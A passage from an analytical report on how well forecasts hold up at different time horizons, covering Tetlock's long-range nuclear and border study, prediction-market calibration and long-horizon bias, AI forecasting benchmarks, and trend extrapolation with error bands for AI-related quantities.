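Forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar pattern when he reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 thought very likely by 2000. Fewer than half of the forecasts overall proved good and timely, compared with about 80 percent of those in computing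 and communications. That is mildly encouraging for AI, though most of those forecasts concerned what machines would do, not how governments would respond.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on forecasts for at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and NASA's outlooks for space. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, but Mullins could verify only 435. Trend analyses again beat expert opinion. Forecasts for ten years, 11 to 20 years and over 20 years all beat an uninformed guess, and no group was more accurate than the others.

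The test was easier for longer-range forecasts, so the results don't show that accuracy stops falling after ten years. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Muehlhauser also finds the random-guess baseline in both studies unconvincing.

Analysts who score old forecasts must decide what the forecasters meant, and reasonable decisions can produce odd results. Muehlhauser gives two examples from Mullins's data. A 1975 forecast of which large antennas would make up the deep-space stations in 1985 counted as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would be employed in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close, but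 the forecast counted as a failure because the scoring treated it as a prediction of when the share would first reach 55 percent, which happened in 1985.

Forecasters can prevent some of this by naming the judges in advance. Metaculus did so for a question on whether "low-energy nuclear reaction" technologies would produce convincing evidence of excess heat by the end of 2018. It named two people to settle the question and three physicists to decide if those two disagreed. This seems well worth copying for AI questions whose terms may shift, although somebody has to make sure the judges are still willing and available years later.

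### Borders and nuclear weapons, 5 to 25 years ahead

By far the best evidence at long distances comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988, 13 forecasters gave probabilities that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered a similar set of questions, plus 40 on whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

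The researchers counted people as specialists if they had studied or written about the topic professionally. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven nuclear and nine border specialists in 1997. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent only about a minute on each country and chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. One always answered "no change". The other set the probability of change on every question to the rate at which change actually occurred over that period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so this baseline was harder to beat. The table gives Brier scores.

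| Topic | Years ahead | Cases that changed | "No change" | Actual frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
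| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the generalists and the baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. They distinguished better between countries that went nuclear and those that did not, giving them average probabilities of 72 and 9 percent at 25 years, compared with the generalists' 52 and 13 percent. When specialists put a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, about half the generalists' rate.

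Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the baselines, but their skill score relative to the actual frequency fell from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25 years. Errors also grew with distance about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of why borders move. If so, an official should ask whether a field has durable knowledge about causes before paying extra for its specialists.

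Accuracy depended on combining forecasts as well as choosing forecasters. Averaging helped most at 25 years, apparently because individual forecasts were so noisy.

The study also contains a test that an analyst can run today, without waiting for any answers. If a risk stays constant, its probability over several equal periods follows from the probability over one:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

where *f* is the chance in one period and *T* the number of periods. A forecaster who gives an event 20 percent over five years should give it 36 percent over ten and 67 percent over 25. Most people who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, although a statistical test found no reliable effect of expertise. Forecasters may have good reason to think that a risk will rise or fall, and with AI they often will, but they should be able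 to give that reason.

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, looking for variables that changed in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years and whose causes were known. They compare the task to that of an engineer assessing a house on a hillside, who cannot say when it will slide but can say that a steep slope and shallow foundations raise the risk. The researchers also left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, since including them would have made skill too easy to show. The same forecasters might have done badly at predicting who would be US president in 2022. Few AI policy questions concern variables that change as slowly as the ones in this study.

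The nuclear result also rests on very few events. Only three countries on the list changed: India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Even these were not independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. At five years the specialists only matched the baselines, because Pakistan's tests were the only change that fell inside any five-year window. The significance tests treat each country at each distance as a separate case, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

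A single shock could have reversed the ranking on another question. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. Specialists said 11 percent on average and generalists 18 percent, and the specialists scored better because no war came. Had one broken out between 1997 and 2007, the generalists would have scored better on the war questions, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. For disasters like this, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, which gives a penalty of −ln(*p*) when an event with probability *p* happens. Someone who gave it 1 percent then scores 4.6, twice the 2.3 of someone who gave it 10 percent. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. Anyone who scores forecasts of AI catastrophes must also choose between these two rules.

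### Do experts fall to chance at five years?

The popular claim that expert forecasting is worthless beyond about five years comes from Tetlock's earlier work. He and a co-author wrote in *Foreign Policy* that at this distance "most experts perform only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps" (quoted on the blog Farnam Street). The Washington Times (2012) went further, reporting that long-term predictions were about as accurate as monkeys throwing darts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner say that accuracy in Tetlock's research declined "toward chance five years out".

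The data come from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock's study of forecasts by political and economic experts. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less with distance than he had expected. The experts' discrimination score, where zero is chance, was 0.027 on questions one to two years ahead and 0.021 on questions mostly three to five years ahead. This means they predicted about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter distance and about 13 percent at the longer one. The average gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies rose from about 15 to 16 percentage points.

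Experts were only modestly accurate even at one or two years, and they were slightly less accurate at the longer distance. Their small lead over people from other fields also disappeared there, with both groups scoring 0.021. But the book had only a few results for ten years and none for 25, and Tetlock and colleagues now say it did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile.

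Chance is also the wrong standard, because a simple rule can beat it. In the same research, experts had trouble beating past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. On such questions they could be better than chance and still have no demonstrated validity, even within five years. Forecasters beat a demanding baseline 10 and 25 years out on borders and nuclear weapons, but the Good Judgment Project's ordinary forecasters were already at chance after about a year, so no single distance fits all these results.

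Estimates of when forecasts become no better than guessing depend heavily on the curve the analyst chooses. niplav fitted two kinds of curve to the same PredictionBook forecasts, and one gave 18 years while the other gave 75 days. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, one curve gave an average of more than 10²⁰ years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted their own curve and projected that the accuracy of border forecasts would fall to that of a constant 50 percent guess just after 50 years, which is a very low bar for rare events. Their curve also tends towards a Brier score of 1 in the distant future, which would mean that forecasters end up certain and wrong, far worse than knowing nothing.

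Some quantities can be forecast decades ahead, in a limited sense. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six statistical models on ten economic variables in many countries. For stable quantities such as the growth rate of income per person, a simple model in which the variable drifts back to its average was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, meaning that its 68 percent intervals contained the outcome roughly as often as they should. The results varied more at 25 years, and no model did well at 50. A well-calibrated interval may be too wide to settle a decision, but it gives a planner a reasonable baseline for a stable series. The computing power used to train AI is not a stable series, because it has grown several-fold a year.

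For the question about new areas in the AI Act, the closest match in Tetlock's data is probably policy change, a category in which experts struggled to beat forecasts based on past frequencies. An analyst could count how often EU laws have gained new areas within seven years, then ask any panel for evidence that its forecasts have beaten a similar rate seven years ahead. A panel that made its first forecasts about AI in 2025 will have no four-year results until 2029.

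## Prediction markets for questions that resolve within a year

Prediction markets, unlike a new expert panel on AI, already have a long record on short-term questions because exchanges settle thousands of contracts every month. One short-term question about the AI Act is whether the European Commission will publish its guidelines for makers of high-risk products by 1 August 2027. In December 2026, that deadline is at most eight months away. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on this question and it trades at 70 cents. An official who wants to use that price needs to know how traders arrived at it and how often events priced at 70 cents happen.

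### How a price comes to stand for a probability

The contract pays $1 if the Commission publishes in time and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 80 percent values the contract at 80 cents and expects to gain 10 cents by buying at 70. A trader who thinks the chance is 60 percent will pay 30 cents for a "no" contract that seems worth 40. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket match these two traders, and the winner collects their combined dollar. If traders bet more money on "yes," its price rises until enough people find "no" attractive. News moves the price in the same way, because whoever hears it first can profit by trading on it.

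The price at which the two sides balance need not equal the average belief. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, set out a simple version of the mathematics. Suppose all traders have the same budget, stake all of it and care only about their expected winnings. At a price of *p* dollars, each "yes" buyer gets budget ÷ *p* contracts, and each "no" buyer gets budget ÷ (1 − *p*). The two kinds of contract have to match in number, which happens only when

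share of traders who buy "yes" = p

If beliefs are spread evenly between 60 and 100 percent, the average belief is 80 percent, but the price settles at 71 cents because at that price 71 percent of traders hold a higher estimate. The gap depends on the assumptions, and when traders are moderately risk-averse, as economists usually find, the price comes close to the average belief.

### Why a distant deadline pulls prices towards 50 cents

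*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives an example of why the time until a contract resolves matters. A trader sees a contract at 50 cents and believes it is worth 60. If she is right, she can expect to gain 10 cents, or 20 percent of her stake, whether the contract resolves tomorrow or in five years, so her annual return is much lower on the five-year contract.

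A trader who knows that a contract priced at 50 cents has an expected payout of 60 cents can expect a 20 percent return. That is excellent if the contract resolves tomorrow, but over five years it is only 3.7 percent a year. In that time, her 50 cents would grow to almost 61 cents in a risk-free bond that pays 4 percent a year, or to about 81 cents in a stock fund that earns 10 percent. She therefore doesn't buy the contract, and the price stays at 50 cents even though she knows it is wrong. If her alternative is the bond, she should avoid any such contract that resolves more than about four and a half years ahead. If it is the stock fund, the limit is about 23 months.

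Tying up money in a contract for a year or less costs traders little. With a year to go, a trader who could earn 4 percent elsewhere will ignore a 50-cent contract only if she thinks it is worth between 48 and 52 cents.

If waiting discouraged both sides equally, the market would merely be thin. But the cost falls more heavily on whoever has to put up more money. Page and Clemen assume that traders want their money to grow by some factor *b* while they wait. Someone who believes the true probability is *q* then buys "yes" only if

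q > p × b

and buys "no" only if

q < 1 − (1 − p) × b

At a price of 80 cents, if traders need an expected payoff of 1.1 times their stake (*b* = 1.1), "yes" buyers must believe the chance is above 88 percent, while "no" buyers need only believe it is below 78 percent, because a "yes" buyer ties up 80 cents and a "no" buyer only 20. For most plausible spreads of opinion, more of the "yes" side drops out and the price falls towards 50 cents. At 20 cents, more of the "no" side drops out and the price rises towards 50 cents. Antweiler's 2012 model, which Maresca summarises, reaches the same conclusion by comparing returns. When the true value is 20 cents, a price that is two cents too low offers a "yes" buyer a return of about 11 percent, while a price that is two cents too high offers a "no" buyer only about 2.5 percent.

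Very low prices are the hardest to interpret. If banks pay 5 percent interest, no one who trades for profit should bet against an event priced at 4 cents with a year to go, because the bet costs 96 cents and can earn at most 4. A price of 4 cents on an AI disaster within the year is therefore compatible with a probability of 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and that difference may matter a great deal to an official. Page and Clemen found trades at such prices, and they suspect that some of these traders enjoy gambling or want to influence people who watch the price.

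### How far off the prices have been

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets that opened on the exchange Intrade between 2002 and 2007, with more than 512,000 trades. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time. For political contracts, the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 percent. This gap between prices and outcomes was larger more than 100 days before a contract ended than closer to its end.

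Buying "yes" above 50 cents and "no" below it would have earned traders an average of 9.55 percent on the later half of the markets. A trader who discounts future money at 25 percent a year would have made no profit after discounting.

The longest of these markets ran for 649 days. Page and Clemen warn, largely on the basis of their model, that markets on events a year or more ahead will have biased prices or no prices.

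Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, had far more data: 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le worked with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen, and fitted this line to groups of trades:

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(odds implied by the price)

If *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1, prices need no correction. Prices are too close to 50 cents when *b* is above 1 and too extreme when it is below 1. On Kalshi, the slope averaged over subjects and trade sizes was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before closing.

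Le corrects a price by leaving out *a* and raising the odds to the power *b*. At 70 cents the odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. Raised to the power 1.32 they become 3.06, a probability of about 75 percent. Political contracts more than a month from closing had a slope of 1.73, which brings the odds to 4.33 and the probability to about 81 percent. The same slope lowers prices below 50 cents, so Kalshi's contract on federal AI legislation, at the 32 cents mentioned earlier, would fall to about 21 percent.

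| Subject (Kalshi) | Slope, last hour | Slope, 1–2 days before | Slope, over a month before | What 70 cents means over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% |

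It would be rash to apply the political slope to every contract on AI policy. Le's last group includes both contracts that close in six weeks and contracts that close in two years, so it doesn't give a specific slope for eight months. Within politics, slopes ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the US Electoral College, depending on the time left, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. The Trump administration contracts are probably closer to AI policy, and at a slope of 0.54 a price of 70 cents would mean only a 61 percent chance. Prices on Polymarket's political contracts needed less correction than Kalshi's, with an average slope of 1.31 against 1.64. Le did not analyse the mixed group that includes technology launches, so there is no separate slope for AI contracts.

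Leaving out *a* also assumes that traders don't generally lean towards "yes". The amateur forecasters on Metaculus leaned that way on distant questions, and traders might too. An analyst could reasonably read a price of 70 cents on an AI bill as a probability between 70 and 80 percent, and avoid plans that depend on the exact figure.

*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, found a milder distortion on Polymarket alone. The overall slope across 188,509 resolved markets was 1.112, which means that a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 72 percent. The slope was steeper further from resolution. Prices cut the baseline's Brier score by about 40 percent (a skill score of 0.398). Politics had the highest skill score of any subject, at 0.565. This is compatible with Le's results, because political prices can separate likely events from unlikely ones very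 well while staying too close to 50 cents, as Cho's forecasts did in the earlier example.

These totals overstate the evidence for prices further from resolution. The thesis used about 1.9 million daily prices, or roughly ten per market, so the typical market must have run for days rather than months. Many markets also concern the same event. When the thesis grouped related markets, the distortion in two of its time bands was no longer statistically significant.

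The best evidence on how accurate prediction markets are several months ahead comes from elections. Maresca cites a study by Berg and colleagues that compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74 percent of the time, and it also beat the polls more than 100 days before the vote. Most questions about AI have no baseline as good as polls are for elections.

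### Whether paying interest solves the problem

If the problem is that waiting costs traders money, exchanges can pay them interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Maresca reported rates of 3.25 percent on Kalshi and 4 percent on Polymarket.

Intrade had tried something similar, paying bank interest on balances above $20,000, but Page and Clemen still found the bias. They think the threshold may have been too high or the rate too low. A skilled trader who expects to make 2 percent per trade can expect to earn more than 10 percent from five trades in a row, so a bank rate doesn't make up for locking that money away. The newer schemes also pay interest on a position's current value, so someone who spends $500 on contracts at 50 cents earns interest on $250 if the price falls to 25 cents.

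Maresca tested the idea with simulated traders. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each started with $10,000. Five had instructions to tolerate high risk and five medium risk. The event's true probability was either 5 or 95 percent. The traders did not know this probability, but each privately saw the results of 200 random draws made at it. They traded for ten rounds and put their remaining money into a safe investment at 4 percent a year or a risky one that averaged 10 percent. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions.

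| Event resolves in | Interest on positions | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error. Interest removed 0.60 of those points, or about 83 percent. That percentage is imprecise, because the statistical uncertainty around the 0.60 ranges from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. When Maresca averaged the errors over all ten rounds, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The effect on participation was much larger and clearer.

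Such a simulation can isolate the effect of tying up money. Distant real events are also harder to forecast, so an inaccurate long-range price may come from tied-up money or from poor information. Maresca gave the traders equally good information at both distances and knew the true probability. The experiment therefore shows that the cost of waiting can by itself keep traders out, and that paying interest can bring them back.

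Maresca also suggests that earlier research overstated the distortion, since Antweiler's model, extended to these conditions, predicted an error of about 6 points, and Page and Clemen had found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. The simulation can't settle that, because its traders differed from human traders in several ways. Page and Clemen suspect that the chance to make a series of quicker bets kept good traders away from Intrade's long contracts, but the simulated traders had only one market. They also could not sell during the two years and received no news. Maresca left out cautious traders because they hardly traded in trial runs. Some human traders also trade for fun.

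Data from real markets would be better, but they were not available in February 2026. Kalshi had paid interest for 16 months and Polymarket for five, so no market had yet run for more than 18 months while paying interest throughout. By December 2026 a few on Kalshi could have done so. Researchers would still need many such markets, along with similar contracts that paid no interest, which are hard to find now that both big exchanges pay it.

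### AI systems as forecasters

An official can also ask an AI system for a probability. This takes minutes and works for questions that no exchange lists. The best tests have the systems forecast events that have not happened yet. Tests on questions that have already resolved are quicker, but the answer may be in a model's training data or turn up in a web search.

Metaculus runs one live test, FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, which Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes, ten professional forecasters and a field of AI "bots" answered 99 of the same questions, on events that resolved between January and May. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten professionals and those of ten bots that had done best on other questions. It then averaged this score:

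100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

The bots scored about −20 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. If the professionals gave 70 percent to something that happened, the bots would score −20 by giving it 57 percent and −0.26 by giving it 69.8 percent. The choice of bots still matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

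De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places on the public leaderboard of the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup on 22 August. De Neufville works with a company that had entered an AI system in the competition.

The other main test is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data series such as economic statistics. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026 (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from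 superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

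Whether any of these forecasters can improve on the market price matters more to an official who already has it. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

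Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Because other people had singled out these two before the analysis, Dominus also tested them without the correction, and both then beat the price by a small margin. ForecastBench's own simple models scored barely better than always forecasting 50 percent when they weren't given the price. They improved a great deal when they were given it, but copying the price would still have scored better.

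Market prices are a hard baseline to beat on questions that resolve within a year. An AI forecast that agrees with the price may be little more than a copy of it, so before counting the two as separate evidence, the official should check whether the system had access to the price.

These tests almost exclusively cover short time horizons. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and that these leaned towards the shortest horizons. No AI system launched in 2026 can have a live three-year record before 2029.

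The questions are also mostly simpler than the ones policy makers ask. A minister may want to know whether incidents would fall *if* the government required licences. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that researchers there think the systems still trail the best superforecasters. People and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within the year. AI had solved one by the time Alexander wrote in November.

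### What to check in a market on an AI question

Without a calibration record for AI contracts, an official has to examine the particular market.

Heavy trading doesn't guarantee that a market is well calibrated. Page and Clemen excluded markets with hardly any trades and found no significant effect of volume on calibration among the rest. In political markets on Kalshi, trades of more than 100 contracts had a calibration slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Le attributes this to large bets from committed partisans on both sides cancelling out, but could not see who was trading and did not find the same effect on Polymarket.

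In a very thin market, however, the displayed price may mean almost nothing. Suppose the best offer to buy is 25 cents and the best offer to sell is 45. Kalshi shows the price of the last trade, which may be weeks old. Polymarket normally shows the midpoint between the two offers, but when they are more than 10 cents apart, as here, it also shows the last trade. The official should look at both offers and at how much money it would take to move the price by ten cents. If a few hundred dollars would do it, a lobbyist who knows the ministry watches the contract could easily move the price. In many experiments, markets have resisted manipulation, but Page and Clemen cite one group that managed to manipulate the Iowa markets, and Maresca cites newer work in which the effects lasted and thin markets were easier to manipulate.

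The resolution rule deserves more attention than the price. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not settle a contract on AI regulation, and Alexander complains that markets' criteria keep catching people out. In the example of the Commission's guidelines, the official could list awkward outcomes, such as the Commission publishing a draft for consultation in July 2027, guidelines for medical devices only, or the full text on 3 August. If the rule counts a draft as publication, a manufacturer waiting for the final version learns little from a price of 70 cents.

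Many AI questions depend on a decision by a few people, such as when a company releases a model or which risk tier it assigns. Trades by insiders who know the answer should bring the price closer to the truth, so a sharp move without public news is worth investigating. Insider trading is more worrying when the traders can change the outcome. A manager who has bet against a release by 30 June can win by delaying it past that date. Page and Clemen note that the price may still be an accurate probability in such cases, but the market has altered the event it was meant to forecast.

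Finally, the official should ask how similar contracts have turned out. An analyst could collect resolved contracts on AI laws, model releases and regulators' deadlines, and record each price eight months before the deadline in the contract's rules. Counting back from the settlement date would distort the result, because "yes" contracts often settle early and would be overrepresented among contracts close to settlement. Several contracts on one event should count as one.

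With 30 or 40 events, the analyst can detect only large errors. Even so, the frequency of past events is a useful check on the price. If traders give the Commission a 70 percent chance of meeting a deadline but it has met only a third of comparable ones, the analyst should find out what the traders know before relying on either number.

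## Extrapolating trends one to three years ahead

Market prices become harder to interpret as deadlines move past a year, and most questions about 2028 have no well-traded contract. But some of these questions concern quantities that have been measured for years. To estimate how much electricity US data centres will use in 2028, or what share of EU companies will use AI, an analyst can fit a curve to past figures and extend it. Drawing the curve takes minutes, but choosing what to fit and working out how wrong the answer could be are harder.

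### Choosing the series, the scale and the window

The analyst first needs a data series whose unit keeps its meaning over time. A kilowatt-hour will be the same in 2028 as it is today. A television set is a poor unit because sets have improved so much that their price does not reflect most of the progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015) met this problem in *How predictable is technological progress?* when they collected the costs of dozens of technologies, and they think better units would have improved their forecasts.

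The second choice is the scale. A straight line assumes that the series grows by the same amount each year on an ordinary scale, and by the same percentage on a logarithmic one. The choice matters especially for a share, which can't pass 100 percent. Suppose 10 percent of companies used AI last year and 20 percent use it this year. Adding 10 points a year for three more years gives 50 percent, while doubling each year gives an impossible 160 percent. If the odds (users divided by non-users) keep growing at the same rate, the answer is 74 percent. Two data points can't show which of these is right, so the analyst has to justify the scale from what is known about how technologies spread.

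The third choice is the fitting window. A long window averages out more noise, but it may include years when the trend had different causes. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened their window from 4 to 16 years, their errors shrank. This favours using all the data only if the process stays the same, and progress in AI has changed pace at least once since 2022.

The fit can be simple. The analyst subtracts the first value in the window from the last, divides by the number of steps between them to get the average change per step, and adds that change to the latest value for each step ahead. Many analysts instead fit a regression line through all the points, which treats each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

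### How the error band widens

Their method treats the series as a *random walk with drift*. If *y* is the logarithm of the quantity, each new value is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the true average step and *n* is random noise with standard deviation *s*. After τ more steps, the series has moved by τ × μ plus the sum of τ new pieces of noise. The analyst doesn't know μ and uses the average of *m* past steps, so the forecast error has two parts:

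error = τ × (true step − estimated step) + sum of τ new pieces of noise

The new noise contributes a variance of τs², because the variances of independent random numbers add up. The estimated step is an average of *m* noisy steps, so its own variance is s²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²s²/m. Past and future noise are independent, so the two parts add:

error variance = s² (τ + τ²/m)

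The typical error is the square root of this. The table shows it in multiples of *s*.

| Steps ahead | With 6 past steps | With 16 past steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 3.46 | 2.87 |

With six past steps of data, the typical forecast error six steps ahead is about 3.2 times the error one step ahead. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for half of the error variance at six steps and more than half beyond that.

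Suppose electricity use has a noise of *s* = 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, the analyst has six yearly steps, and the central forecast for three years ahead is 300 terawatt-hours. The typical error is 0.08 × 2.12, or 0.17. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 253 to 356 terawatt-hours, which should contain the outcome roughly two times in three. A 95 percent range needs about 2.6 typical errors either way instead of the usual two, because six steps also give only a rough estimate of *s*.

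### Tests on costs and economic series

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*, making the forecasts that someone could have made in the past. For each technology, they used six years of costs to forecast the cost in each later year, then moved forward a year and repeated. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

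The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones, so the noise was not independent. An analyst using the simple formula should therefore widen the band by about 40 percent (a factor of the square root of two). In the electricity example, the range becomes roughly 236 to 381. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

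These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. However, the cost data in the test include real changes of trend, and the errors still followed the formula.

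Faster progress also came with more noise. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2 percent a year with very little variation, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year and varied enormously. An AI series that grows several-fold a year probably needs a wide forecast range even if its recent points lie close to a line.

More elaborate versions of the method have helped only a little. *Wright's law* relates cost to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the law on past data and found that it beat the time trend only slightly and usually missed in the same direction as the trend did. It also requires a forecast of production.

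*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared trend models with expert forecasts for six energy technologies, checking forecasts that started from various past years against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. Almost all the forecasts from both methods were too pessimistic about progress. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying given the experts' record. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and energy technologies whose costs move together, so it may amount to few independent tests.

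Economic forecasts show how important it is to match the model to the data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West used 136 series of about 150 years each. For series that wander, such as interest rates, a random walk's 68 percent range contained the average of the next 10 years 70 percent of the time in the median case. The figure was 13 percent for a model that assumes values scatter around a fixed average. For series that do return to an average, such as income growth, the random walk's ranges contained the outcome 95 percent of the time, but they were over six times as wide and so of little use.

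Lunsford and West had at least 48 years of data before each forecast. An analyst with five years of figures on AI adoption can't tell statistically which kind of series they form. Even Lunsford and West's long record holds at most ten separate 10-year periods and four separate 25-year periods for a country's growth rate, so their 25-year results rest on little independent evidence.

### Eight curves for AI progress

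For AI itself, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the most direct test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried eight curves on four measures: its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale; METR's task time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

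Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It scored predictions of the next data point and of all data points within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and used the six-month predictions as its main test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

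On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suspects this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

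The paired lines' success is of limited use to a forecaster, because Epoch's researchers knew in April 2026 that reasoning models had changed the pace of progress. An analyst in June 2024, when the earliest ECI test begins, would have had no reason to draw a second line. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. Those curves may be close six months ahead but differ widely three years ahead.

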